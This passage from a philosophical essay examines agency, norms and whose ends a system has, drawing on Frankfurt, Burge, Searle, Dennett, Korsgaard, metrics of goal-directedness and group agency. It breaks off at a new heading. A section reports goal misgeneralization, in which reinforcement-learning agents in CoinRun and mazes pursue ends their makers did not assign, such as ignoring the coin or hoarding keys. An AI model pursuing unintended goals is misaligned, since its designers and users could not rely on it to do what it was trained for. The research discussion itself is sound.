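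A failure may matter more to the strong thesis than these successes. *Adults show selective responses to unreliability based on the strength of counterevidence* describes a study in which 2-year-old children, dogs and pigs watched one person who always indicated where a reward was and another who was right only half the time. When the two people later used a new signal, neither the children nor the animals trusted the unreliable one any less. If acting required a grasp of how good one's evidence is, these results would count against saying that 2-year-olds act, yet they do seem to act.

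### The spider and the strings

In a 1978 essay, Harry Frankfurt compared two spiders. One walks along the ground, and the other's legs move in the same way because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. The first spider moves its legs, whereas the
 movement of the second spider's legs happens to it. The same contrast holds between raising your arm and having someone else lift it, and we can draw it without supposing that a spider has any conception of itself or of what it ought to do. The strong thesis has to put both spiders in the same class as the falling stone.

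Frankfurt thought that a movement is an action only if the creature as a whole guides it, so having a purpose is not enough. A person's pupils widen as the light fades and go on adjusting if it changes, but a mechanism in her guides them, rather than the person as a whole. Likewise, the woman whose hand picked up the fish bones did not guide its movement.

It is hard to say what makes guidance belong to the whole creature in the case of a spider, and harder for simpler organisms. The American philosopher Tyler Burge proposed an account of what he calls primitive agency in 2009 and returned to it in his book *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he grounds agency in "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from the individual's "central behavioral capacities" and not just from its subsystems. A paramecium, a single-celled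 organism, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated rhythm. Its swimming seems to meet this description, but its digestion, though also useful to it, does not.

Burge does not require a primitive agent to be conscious or to represent anything. In his sense, an animal perceives an object only if it can represent something about the object as constant while the stimulation reaching its senses varies, as when we see a person walking away as staying the same size. An amoeba is sensitive to light, but we can explain its response by what the light does to its surface. Calling its state an "inaccurate representation" when things go wrong would explain nothing, just as it would explain nothing about a thermostat. If Burge is right, agency evolved before perception and long before self-consciousness.

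Burge also distinguishes the accuracy of a perception from the success of a biological function, which are easy to confuse. An animal that often perceives predators that aren't there misrepresents its surroundings, but the false alarms may increase its fitness if they make it stronger and more agile. The same behaviour can therefore fail by one standard and succeed by the other, and the animal need not be aware of either standard.

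Pollon (2019) argues in *Agency in the Natural World* that Burge's account is trivial because no observation could refute it. The difficulty is with the word "central". Pollon considers whether an organism's central capacities might be those that its cell nucleus produces or unifies, or those that depend on a central nervous system. Neither reading would suit an account meant to cover even the simplest organisms, since a bacterium has no nucleus and a paramecium has no nervous system. If "central" instead means whatever produces the behaviour of the whole organism, the account is a tautology.

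A definition does not have to be refutable in the way a prediction is, so "trivial" may be too harsh. Still, a definition of agency should help us with the cases we were unsure about, and Burge's helps more with the spider, where we were already fairly sure, than with the bacterium. Pollon's alternative does better. He proposes that the simplest agents are organisms that move towards the best place for them overall, given several needs that may compete, and he supports this with the behaviour of a single-celled alga and a water flea. An experimenter can test whether an organism acts in this sense. If it merely reacted to light, it would swim towards the light however harmful the water there was, whereas an agent would settle where the light and the water together suit it best. Swimming up a sugar gradient would not by itself make a bacterium an agent on this test.

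### Norms from staying alive

"Best for the organism" is a normative phrase, and nothing so far has explained where its standard comes from. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, point out that a bacterium can fail to climb a sugar gradient, whereas it makes little sense to say that a planet has failed to follow its orbit. A coffee machine can also fail but, like the thermostat, only by the standards of the people who designed it or use it.

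One popular account finds the bacterium's standard in its ancestry. Ruth Millikan holds, roughly, that a trait works properly if it does what natural selection favoured it for doing, which would also explain how a honeybee's dance can go wrong. Barandiaran and Egbert look instead to how the organism is organised now. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who noticed that a living thing, unlike a stone, has to do something to go on existing. A bacterium that stopped taking in food and replacing its parts would soon break down. Some conditions are therefore good for it and others bad, whatever anybody thinks, and its own activity determines which. If that is right, an important question is whether a machine's own activity could also make some conditions good or bad for it.

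Barandiaran and Egbert built a mathematical model to make this idea precise. Their imaginary cell consists of chemicals that turn food into more of themselves. Let *A* be the concentration of these chemicals and *F* the concentration of food. *A* rises as the chemicals convert food, and it falls because the reaction also runs backwards and because the chemicals decay. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, *A* changes at the rate

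0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*.

If *F* stays at 1.4 and *A* is 3, the rate is about +1.3, so *A* grows until it levels off at about 7.6. If *A* is 1, the rate is about −0.4, so *A* falls to zero and the cell dies. The boundary between these outcomes is at an *A* of about 1.76. If *F* stays below about 1.1, *A* decays to zero however much of it the cell starts with.

The equation divides the cell's possible states into regions. In the viable region, the cell will survive if its surroundings stay as they are. In the precarious region, it will die unless its surroundings improve. A cell with *A* at 3 and *F* at 1 is losing *A* at a rate of about 0.5, but a prompt rise in *F* to 1.4 would save it. In the terminal region, the cell is still alive, but *A* is so low that *F* could not rise fast enough to save it.

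Older models distinguished only between life and death, so they could not represent an organism doing badly and then recovering. The precarious region makes this possible. To measure how much the cell needs, Barandiaran and Egbert calculate, for each precarious state, the smallest steady increase in *F* that would bring the cell back to safety in time. They call the set of these values the "normative field". They say the cell establishes the norm because its own chemistry fixes the values.

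### A cell that can make mistakes

They then let the cell swim. It keeps going straight while the food seems to increase and tumbles in a random new direction when the food seems to decrease, roughly as the bacterium *Escherichia coli* does. Random errors in its measurements sometimes make it misjudge the change. Barandiaran and Egbert say that the cell follows the norm when the effect of its behaviour correlates positively with the normative field, meaning that the behaviour changes *F* in the direction the cell needs.

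In one run, the cell starts far from the food, drifts slightly in the wrong direction, then turns towards the food but dies before reaching it. In another, it starts closer, takes two wrong turns and survives. So a cell can fail while following its norm or survive despite departing from it. Someone who has promised to return a book can likewise fail despite trying to keep the promise, or break it without consequences. But unlike that person, the cell does not regard anything as requiring it to swim towards food. What Barandiaran and Egbert call norm-following is a way of conforming to a norm.

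Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that little connects the cell's behaviour to its needs. The cell responds to the food outside it and not to its own chemical state, so a dying cell and a flourishing one swim by the same rule. The rule works only because more food is always good for this cell. If someone added a chemical that the cell mistook for food but could not digest, it would swim towards that just as reliably and starve. They write that such a system follows its norm "blindly", and they question whether we should call it an agent. They add that the norm has no effect on the cell, since it concerns what *would* happen to the cell in various conditions.

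Their remedy is to make the cell's swimming depend on *A* as well as on *F*, so that the process that determines what the cell needs, and so sets the norm, also affects what it does. They cite experiments in which many species of bacteria seem to swim in ways that depend on their metabolism. Even with this change, the cell would have no idea that it was doing anything well or badly.

A more basic worry about deriving norms from self-maintenance is that a candle flame also maintains itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it goes out if it runs short of air. If needing certain conditions to continue were enough to establish a norm, a flame that went out would have failed at something, which few people would want to say. Barandiaran and Egbert can answer that an agent must also be a distinct individual and must regulate its own interactions with its surroundings, but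 they concede that the cell in their model may not meet either condition. The model shows how to measure a cell's success once we grant that it has a norm, but does less to explain why the cell has a norm and the flame does not.

### Responding to better and worse

*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), an article in the journal *Adaptive Behavior*, responds to the problem of blind norm-following with a stricter requirement. For behaviour to be normatively guided, the organism must discriminate between better and worse in the present, and this must guide what it does. Behaviour that is good for the organism only by chance, or only because of past learning or selection, does not qualify. The article takes its lead from human experience. Someone who feels vaguely uncomfortable in a chair may shift about until she feels better, without knowing what was wrong or having a particular position in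 mind. The question is whether something without experiences could do the equivalent.

People also fail this requirement in some respects. High levels of radiation harm us, but we cannot sense them, so we walk into them if nobody has put up a sign. The norm applies to us but does not guide what we do. The same is true of Barandiaran and Egbert's model for almost everything except food. The article calls it the autopoietic model, from the Greek for "self-making", and compares it with two others.

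The thermodynamic model comes from experiments with metal beads in a thin layer of oil. When the experimenters apply a high voltage, the beads form branching trees. The trees repair themselves after damage, move towards sources of energy, change shape to get past obstacles and sweep to and fro, collecting charge from the surface of the oil. An observer who did not know about the apparatus might well think they were foraging. The autopoietic model lacks this responsiveness. But the trees also tend towards states in which they dissipate energy faster, and this tendency may explain everything they do, in which case their survival is a side effect. It is also doubtful whether a tree is the sort of individual that could have a norm, because much of what keeps it going, including the voltage, is part of the experimenters' equipment.

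Terrence Deacon, an American anthropologist, designed his "autogen" model to supply such an individual. It combines two chemical processes that would each run down if left alone. In one, a set of catalysts help to produce each other, and in the other, molecules assemble themselves into a shell, as they do in a virus. The catalysts produce the shell's molecules as a by-product, and the shell stops the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the catalysts can start reacting again and build a new one. The autogen is more plausibly maintaining *itself* than the beads are. However, it does little besides holding together and re-forming, and it has the structure that lets it do this because structures of this kind lasted while others did not. That is an explanation by past selection, which the article had ruled out as insufficient.

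So none of the models meets all of the article's requirements. The article suggests that an organism could rely on a proxy instead of sensing how well it is doing overall. The proxy would have to be something that usually goes with doing well, such as the concentration of sugar, and the organism's own self-maintaining processes would have to direct its response.

This is a sensible account of how simple organisms manage, but it drops part of the original requirement. A bacterium that follows sugar responds to something that is in fact better for it, but it does not respond to it *as* better, since it would follow the indigestible imitation too. People also follow proxies, since we like sweet things without checking whether they are good for us, but a proxy can stop attracting a more complex animal. Hurley mentions that rats become less inclined to approach a food after it has been associated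 with nausea. The rat's response depends on how the food has turned out for it, which is closer to a response to better and worse than anything in the three models. A bacterium whose swimming depended on its metabolism would be a small step in the same direction.

### Success and failure without a grasp of either

A defender of the strong thesis can accept most of this. She can say that success and failure are real *for* the cell, the spider and the rat, but that none of them grasps that it has succeeded or failed. A cell that takes a wrong turn is worse off, but only we can recognize this, by comparing what it did with what it needed.

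The reply is correct about cells and probably about spiders, but it does not establish the strong thesis. It shows that these creatures lack something without showing that action requires it. Davidson did argue, as Pollon recounts, that animals have no language and therefore do not act. This argument fails, like the similar one from Brandom's work, because the hunting lion's behaviour makes sense in terms of what she wants and perceives, though she cannot speak.

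The defender could instead reserve the word "action" for what self-conscious beings do. She would then need another word to distinguish a spider that walks from one moved by strings, and a rat's salivating from its pressing a lever that it will stop pressing once the lever no longer brings food. That word would cover trying, failing and trying again, and it would apply to people as well, so it would have most of the uses that "action" has now.

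One clear case of action without self-conscious commitment is enough to refute the strong thesis, and animals that change their means when the old ones stop working provide many. The case is weaker for simpler organisms. An explanation of a rat's behavior that leaves out what the rat wants and perceives will miss the pattern in what it does, whereas a description of a bacterium's receptors and the motors that drive it may leave nothing out. Bacteria may act in the thin sense of doing things themselves, but the objection to the strong thesis does not depend on them.

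The weaker thesis holds up better, because it is consistent with animals acting. Cells conform to norms and rats adjust their behaviour to its results, but neither show any sign of taking a norm to require what they do. Chimpanzees threaten the thesis less than they seem to, though they look like the hardest case for it. If they switched boxes because they recognised that their own belief rested on a bad clue, they were representing themselves as believers and so had some self-consciousness. That would make them candidates for commitment, not a counterexample to a claim about beings that lack self-consciousness. If they were thinking only about stones and boxes, they were not acting in the light of a norm about evidence.

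A real counterexample would be a creature that treats what it did as a mistake without representing itself as the one who made it. Okrent's lion is still the best candidate. After a misjudged pounce, she might think something like "too soon" and wait longer next time. That thought, if she has it, is about the pounce and not about her. A defender of the weaker thesis has to show either that the lion has no such thought and merely adjusts, as a rat does when a lever stops working, or that no creature can grasp that a pounce was a mistake without also grasping whose mistake it was.

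## Ends of one's own, assigned ends and as-if ends

Whatever the lion makes of a misjudged pounce, catching the buffalo is her end and nobody else's. A thermostat's behaviour is goal-directed too, but the householder chose the goal. One way to explain the difference appeals to commitment, and it leads to a general conclusion about machines:

1. A being has an end of its own only if it acts in the light of a norm.
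2. Acting in the light of a norm requires self-conscious commitment.
3. Non-conscious systems have no self-conscious commitments.
4. So non-conscious systems have no ends of their own.
5. So their ends are only as-if ends, which we attribute to them because doing so helps us predict their behaviour.

Premise 2 is the restrictive half of the weaker thesis, which has not been refuted so far, although the examples of the lion and the child who counts by twos make it harder to defend. Premise 3 is trivially true if "non-conscious" means lacking self-consciousness, but if the term means lacking experiences, premise 3 needs a further premise linking commitment to feeling. Even if we grant premises 2 and 3, the argument fails because premise 1 conflates two kinds of ownership, and the step from 4 to 5 leaves out ends that are neither a system's own nor as-if.

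### Endorsing an end and having one

An addict may loathe his craving for heroin. In one sense, getting heroin is then not an end of his own, because he does not endorse it. Yet he wants the drug and goes out to find it, so the end is his and not merely that of a maker, a user or an interpreter. Premise 1 is plausible as a claim about endorsement, since endorsing an end means thinking it worth pursuing. But the contrast with as-if ends concerns whether a system has an end at all, and the lion has one without ever considering whether buffalo are worth hunting.

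Even a demanding account of ownership gives premise 1 little support. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons of its own if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, and endorse or revise them as a result. He offers this as a sufficient condition and leaves open whether a system could own its reasons in a less sophisticated way. He also assumes that acting for reasons does not require phenomenal consciousness, though he acknowledges that this is controversial.

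Dung also describes a way of pursuing ends that involves no reflection. In what psychologists call goal-directed control, a system represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and it chooses the action with the highest expected value. In habitual control, it has learned only which actions tend to be rewarded in which situations. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food later makes it ill. If the rat is under goal-directed control, it will press less the next time it sees the lever. If it is acting from habit, it will keep pressing until it learns that the results are no longer worth having. This gives us good reason to say that food was the end of the rat that pressed less, and the explanation involves no norm.

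### Thirsty people, thirsty words and thirsty lawns

The step from 4 to 5 assumes that an end is as-if unless the system owns it. The American philosopher John Searle drew a distinction about intentionality that shows what this assumption leaves out. Intentionality is the property of being about or directed at something, as a belief is about the weather or a wish is directed at a drink.

A thirsty man is in a state directed at drinking, however anyone else interprets it. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The French words "j'ai soif" are also about thirst, but only because people use them that way, so their intentionality is derived. When a gardener says that her lawn is thirsty, she means only that it behaves as if it wanted water. Jafarov (2019) explains in *Intentionality and Perception* that Searle applies only the notion of intrinsic intentionality to mental states. The Routledge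 Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that he grounds the meaning of language in the more basic intentionality of the mind and brain.

Applied to ends, this gives three categories. The lion's end is intrinsic, the thermostat's is derived from the householder's, and a stone has an end only in the sense that someone might say it "seeks" the ground. Searle insisted on separating the last category because almost anything can be described this way. Water running downhill behaves as if it were trying to reach the bottom by the easiest route, but nobody thinks it has a mind.

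An assigned end corresponds to Searle's derived category, and it is easiest to tell from an as-if end when something breaks. *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted* (Vaesen 2006) describes a driver who discovers that he left his headlights on and they now glow only dimly. He says that the car ought to start, but he predicts that it won't. If starting were only an as-if end, attributed because it helps with prediction, he would have no reason to attribute it to this car. He attributes it because starting is part of what cars are for. By contrast, someone who says that a pen he drops "ought" to fall is only predicting. If it stayed in the air, he would be astonished, but he would not think it a bad pen, as he would if it released no ink.

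Some philosophers deny that artefacts are subject to norms. Vaesen discusses two of them, Joseph Raz and Jonathan Dancy, who explain norms in terms of reasons, which only agents have. On Dancy's view, "a knife ought to be sharp" is not a normative claim unless it favours some action, for instance by giving an engineer a reason to make sharp knives. Vaesen replies with the case of a car that is simply old. It is a poor means of transport, but its designer did nothing wrong, since nobody can build a car that never wears out. A car can therefore fail without anyone having breached a duty. The standard it fails to meet is real, but depends on people's purposes. The example doesn't show that a car could fail in a world where nobody wanted to travel, and an assigned end doesn't require that it could.

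### Dennett's reply

Daniel Dennett, another American philosopher, denied that people have a special kind of end that machines can only borrow or imitate. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes a strategy for predicting behaviour. We treat a thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone playing chess against a computer cannot trace what happens in its circuits, but she can predict that it will take an undefended queen. We predict one another in the same way. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail has beliefs and goals, and no deeper fact makes some of these goals real and others as-if.

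Observers are still not free to attribute any goal they like. Following Dennett, Dung takes the minimal kind of goal-directedness to consist in objective patterns of behaviour that we can discern from the intentional stance. A chess program has such patterns, but a table does not. Saying that a pocket calculator aims to get its sums right adds nothing to our predictions. Nor does attributing a goal to the stone, since we can already predict from the law of gravity where it will go.

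Dennett defends his view with a thought experiment in which you have yourself frozen until the twenty-fifth century and build a robot to carry your capsule. The robot has to find energy, avoid dangers and make its own decisions for four hundred years, in circumstances you cannot foresee. Searle would say that its ends are derived from yours. But natural selection built us to carry our genes in much the same way, so Dennett argues that if the robot's ends are derived, ours are too.

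Searle can answer that natural selection has no purposes, so there is nothing from which our ends could be derived. He seems right about the word "derived", but the story still shows that where an end came from does not determine whose it is. A woman may want to be a doctor only because her parents raised her to want it, and still want it for herself.

It is less clear that Dennett has shown that no further fact separates the thirsty man from the chess program. The man will suffer if he does not get a drink, whereas a program that loses its queen will probably lose the game without, as far as anyone can tell, anything bad happening to the program itself. The intentional stance lets us predict both while ignoring this difference.

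### What is good for a knife

Korsgaard's *Animal Selves and the Good* explains the difference without mentioning commitment. We call a knife good if it cuts well, and a whetstone good for the knife because it keeps the blade sharp. Korsgaard calls this the functional sense of "good". It does not imply that anything is good from the knife's point of view, since knives have none. A final good, in her terms, is worth having for its own sake from the point of view of the creature whose good it is.

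Korsgaard thinks that final goods "came into the world with animals". Rain is functionally good for a plant, as a whetstone is for a knife, but a plant, unlike a knife, maintains its own functioning. An animal also perceives the world and finds what it perceives attractive or repellent. Food is functionally good for a hungry cat because it keeps the cat alive, and the cat is also drawn to it. Through such feelings, the things that keep an animal functioning become the ends of its action, and so become final goods.

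Ends explain what animals do to varying degrees. Korsgaard compares two fish that bite at a piece of tinsel floating on the water. One gives up as soon as it perceives that the tinsel is inedible, so it must have been trying to get something to eat. The other keeps biting. The biological function of its snapping is to get food, but it hardly matters whether we say the fish itself is after food or something bright.

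Ageing poses a problem for Korsgaard's claim that an animal's function is to maintain itself. Most animals age and die even if they escape accidents, and this may well be useful to their species. If ageing is built into an animal, why say that its function is to maintain itself, and not its species or its genes? Korsgaard answers that what is functionally good depends on a point of view. A conscious animal identifies with the self that feels and acts, so ageing can be bad for it even if it benefits its species. This answer works for the cat, but if a bacterium has no point of view, it is hard to see why its success should be measured by its own survival and not that of its genes.

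In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard applies this account to machines. She imagines a conscious machine whose feelings of good and bad guide it to pursue what keeps it functioning, and says that "she would be an animal, by my definition". So it does not matter whether somebody made the machine or whether it can ask if its ends are worth pursuing. Korsgaard, a Kantian, therefore rejects premise 1 of the argument about as-if ends.

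The definition may be too narrow, because felt value may be enough to make an end one's own, even without self-maintenance. Suppose a conscious machine delights in building cars, is distressed when it builds them badly, and feels nothing about its own repair. Its feelings do not guide it to maintain itself, so it does not seem to be an animal in Korsgaard's sense. But building good cars would matter from its point of view, and that seems enough to make building them an end of its own.

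### The agent that ran past the coin

A machine with no feelings could still have a goal that nobody gave it. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the computer game CoinRun. The player's character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program so that actions leading to reward become more likely. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

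After training the agent, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers distinguish this failure, in which the agent's skills carry over to new levels but the intended goal does not, from a failure of skill, such as dying or getting stuck.

Counting only the coins collected would have hidden the result. A follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), trained an agent on 100,000 levels and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of the levels where the coin had been moved, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent picked up most of its coins in passing, and its small advantage may only reflect being better at staying alive.

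Nobody assigned the agent the goal of reaching the end of the level. Its makers assigned the coin, and would have called running past it a mistake. Experiments can show that some descriptions of what the agent was doing are wrong. This is a reply to anyone who might defend the argument about as-if ends by saying that "reaching the end" is just our way of summing up what the agent did. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall rather than simply moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting it play levels in which it could pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went straight through and kept going right.

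The same experiment shows how hard it can be to find a machine's goal by looking inside it. One part of the program chose moves, and another estimated how much reward was still to come. These estimates were used to help train the first part. They were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin did not detectably change them. So the part that looks most like a record of what the program values would have shown us neither the makers' goal nor the goal that explains the program's behaviour.

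Other agents acquired unassigned goals in different ways. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, which required keys, and trained in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys became plentiful, it went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although it could use only half. Collecting keys had been a means of opening chests during training, but it now explained the agent's behaviour better than opening chests did.

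Small changes in training could also change the goal. Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to go for the coin. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

The original agent's behaviour was goal-directed, because it adjusted to new levels to reach the same outcome. The outcome was not an assigned end but was more than an as-if end, since claims about it could be true or false. But there is little reason to call it an end of the agent's own in any sense that involves a stake in the result. The agent had no commitments and presumably no feelings, and it did not need to reach the end of a level to continue existing. So conclusion 5 is false even if conclusion 4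 is true.

### Would it adapt?

Two groups of researchers have tried to define goals precisely enough to detect them in machines. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. By this definition, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

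In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70,

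and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes, so that the mouse slips the wrong way three times out of four. Choosing left now gives the 0.70 chance. A mouse that learns about the change and starts choosing left was choosing right *in order to* get the cheese. The test of whether an animal salivates in order to get food rests on the same idea.

Kenton and colleagues can also separate ends from means. The mouse's position is only a means, because the mouse would stop adjusting to changes in the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese.

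By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the policy is fixed once training ends. If the controls of CoinRun were reversed, the trained program would presumably keep pressing the key that used to move it right. Training with reversed controls would have produced a different policy, so the program and its training process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

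This definition usefully corrects the idea that a goal must be located wholly inside the machine that pursues it. But it leaves open whose goal it is. It treats a thermostat and a bacterium alike, although the thermostat's creation process includes people with purposes and the bacterium's is natural selection, which has none.

### How much does the goal help us predict?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict what it does. They replace the yes-or-no test with a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. A candidate goal is a function *U* that gives each outcome a score. The MEG of a policy π with respect to *U* is

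MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*n*) ) ].

Here *d* is what the system does when it observes *s*, *n* is the number of options it has, and the sum runs over its decisions. E is the average over what the system actually does. Each *m* models how something pursuing *U* might behave. It achieves a certain average score on *U* and is otherwise as random as possible, so the models range from very bad at pursuing *U* to perfect. MEG measures how much better the best of these models predicts the system's behaviour than random guessing.

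Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a mouse that can smell it goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its average accuracy is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 ≈ −0.50.

Random guessing gives log 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options, and one that moved at random would score 0.

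A perfect thermostat runs the boiler whenever the room is too cold and stops it whenever the room is too warm. If the two conditions are equally likely, its MEG is 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse's. If someone reverses its wires so that it heats only warm rooms, it still scores 0.69, because MacDermott and colleagues count systematic avoidance of a goal as equal to its pursuit. They note that a minus sign could mark the difference. But the sign would show only whether the thermostat pursues or avoids the goal, not whether it makes a mistake by any standard of its own.

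The measure also depends on what we choose to count as a decision. If we described the stone as "choosing" between falling and hovering, and scored outcomes by how low it ended up, it too would get 0.69. Kenton and colleagues' method has a similar problem, since the decisions and goals it identifies depend on which variables the model includes. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method can find an agent in one description of a mouse's situation but not in another description of the same situation.

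A high score on *U* does not necessarily mean that the system is aiming at *U* either. In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predicted the same moves, so no measure based only on those levels could have distinguished them. MacDermott and colleagues found a milder version of the problem when they measured the best policies in a small grid world. The score for the official goal fell from 37.8 when the goal was a single square to 16.8 when any of three squares would do, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The policy still headed consistently for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its moves better.

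They therefore present MEG as a measure of *evidence* for goal-directedness. It can help us find out which outcome a system pursues and how consistently, but not whether the system has any stake in reaching it.

### Five tests of ownership

The discussion has produced five rival tests of whether an end is a system's own:

- **Commitment:** the system holds itself to the end, by criteria such as accepting criticism when it falls short.
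- **Felt value:** reaching the end feels good to the system, or failing feels bad.
- **Self-maintenance:** pursuing the end helps to keep the system in existence.
- **History:** selection or learning gave the system its behaviour because that behaviour reached the end.
- **Predictive use:** attributing the end helps us predict what the system does.

Commitment is too demanding because it excludes the cat, and predictive use is too lenient because it admits the thermostat. The other three classify the stone, thermostat, cat and person as expected, but differ on the remaining cases.

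Each of the three also faces objections. The car-building machine suggests that self-maintenance is unnecessary. Training reinforced the CoinRun agent for running right only because this led to the coin, so by the history test the agent's end is the coin, which it ignores. An accidental duplicate of a cat would have no history, but it would surely be trying to catch the mouse. Felt value fits our judgements about animals best, though it may be only one way for a system to have a stake in what it does.

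| Case | Commitment | Felt value | Self-maintenance | History | Predictive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling stone | No | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Only its designers' | Yes, for one simple goal |
| Bacterium | No | Presumably not | Yes | Yes, by natural selection | Some |
| Cat chasing a mouse | No sign of it | Very probably | Yes | Yes, by selection and learning | Yes |
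| Person keeping a promise | Yes | Usually | Not directly | Yes, mainly by learning | Yes |
| Company giving refunds | Disputed | Only its members' | Partly, if refunds keep customers | Partly, if it keeps policies that work | Yes |
| Language-model agent repairing a program | Disputed | Unknown | No | Yes, by training | Yes |

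## Whether commitment requires conscious experience, with organisations as a test

The company that gives refunds seems to meet all four criteria of commitment. Suppose its policy allows refunds within thirty days, and a clerk turns a customer away on day 28. When the customer complains, the company writes back that it broke its own policy, refunds her and retrains its clerks, although this costs money. It can also represent itself as itself. If its lawyers demand compensation from a firm called Northgate and then discover that Northgate is a branch of the company, they will drop the demand, much as Perry stopped searching once he realised that he was the shopper with the torn sack.

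Few people think that a company feels anything. If a company is still committed to its policy, then commitment to a norm does not require conscious experience. But the company would be a poor test if it did have feelings, or if the commitment really belonged to its members.

### Whether a company feels anything

Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found that people were much less willing to attribute feelings than intentions to groups. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) cites this finding and a later study suggesting that the intuition varies between cultures. Intuition is also weak evidence about something as unlike us as a group. Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, since it integrates information at least as well as a small mammal does.

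List disagrees, relying on integrated information theory, which holds that a system's level of consciousness depends on how strongly its parts affect one another. To measure this, we divide the system into two parts, fix the present state of one, set the other at random, and calculate how uncertain the first part's next state becomes. We then swap the parts and add the two results. The system's score, Φ, is the sum for the division at which the parts affect each other least, after adjusting for their sizes.

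Suppose two switches each copy the other's last position. If we fix one and randomise the other, the fixed switch's next position is completely uncertain, which is 1 bit. The same is true the other way round, so Φ is 2. If each switch reverses its own position at every step, neither affects the other and Φ is 0. A company's departments run largely independently, and most of its information processing happens inside its members' heads, so List expects its Φ to be far below a mouse's.

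This is an estimate rather than a calculation, and the theory is controversial. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has described a system that would have a very high Φ but do only mechanical number-crunching. His example shows only that a high Φ is not enough for consciousness, whereas List needs only the claim that it is necessary. It is reasonable to assume that companies feel nothing, though this could turn out to be wrong.

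### Three judges and a verdict

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group's judgements can differ from those of its members. In one of their examples, which Pauer-Studer sets out in *A Constitutive Account of Group Agency*, a committee of three judges must decide whether a defendant broke a contract. He is liable if and only if he was obliged not to do a certain thing and did it.

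| | Was he obliged not to do it? | Did he do it? | Is he liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. List and Pettit also have a general proof that, for connected questions like these, no way of combining individual views can meet all of four conditions:

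- It works whatever consistent views the members hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of views.
- It gives every member equal weight.
- It settles each question only by the members' views on that question, and in the same way for every question.

Majority voting meets every condition except consistency. List and Pettit think a group does best to give up the last condition and let its answers to some questions depend on its answers to others. If the judges vote on the two premises and infer the conclusion, the defendant is liable although two of the three judges think he is not. If they vote only on the conclusion, he is not liable, and the court has no view about why.

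A group's judgment can differ even more from its members' judgments. Suppose there is a third premise, such as that the contract was valid, and each judge rejects a different one. Every premise then passes by two votes to one, so a court that votes on premises must find the defendant liable, even though all three judges believe the defendant is not liable.

The same thing can happen to a company over several months. In January, its board of three votes two to one to give customers thirty days to return goods. In February, it votes two to one that a certain parcel came back in time. In March, it votes two to one against the refund, because one director thinks the parcel was late and another never liked the policy. The board must now overrule the March majority, revise an earlier decision or break its own policy. Another majority vote on the refund will not resolve the conflict. Someone has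 to notice the conflict and treat it as the board's problem, and the board needs some way of deciding which of its judgements to give up. If it pays the refund because its policy requires it to, it holds to a norm against the current wishes of most of its members.

### What a decision procedure leaves out

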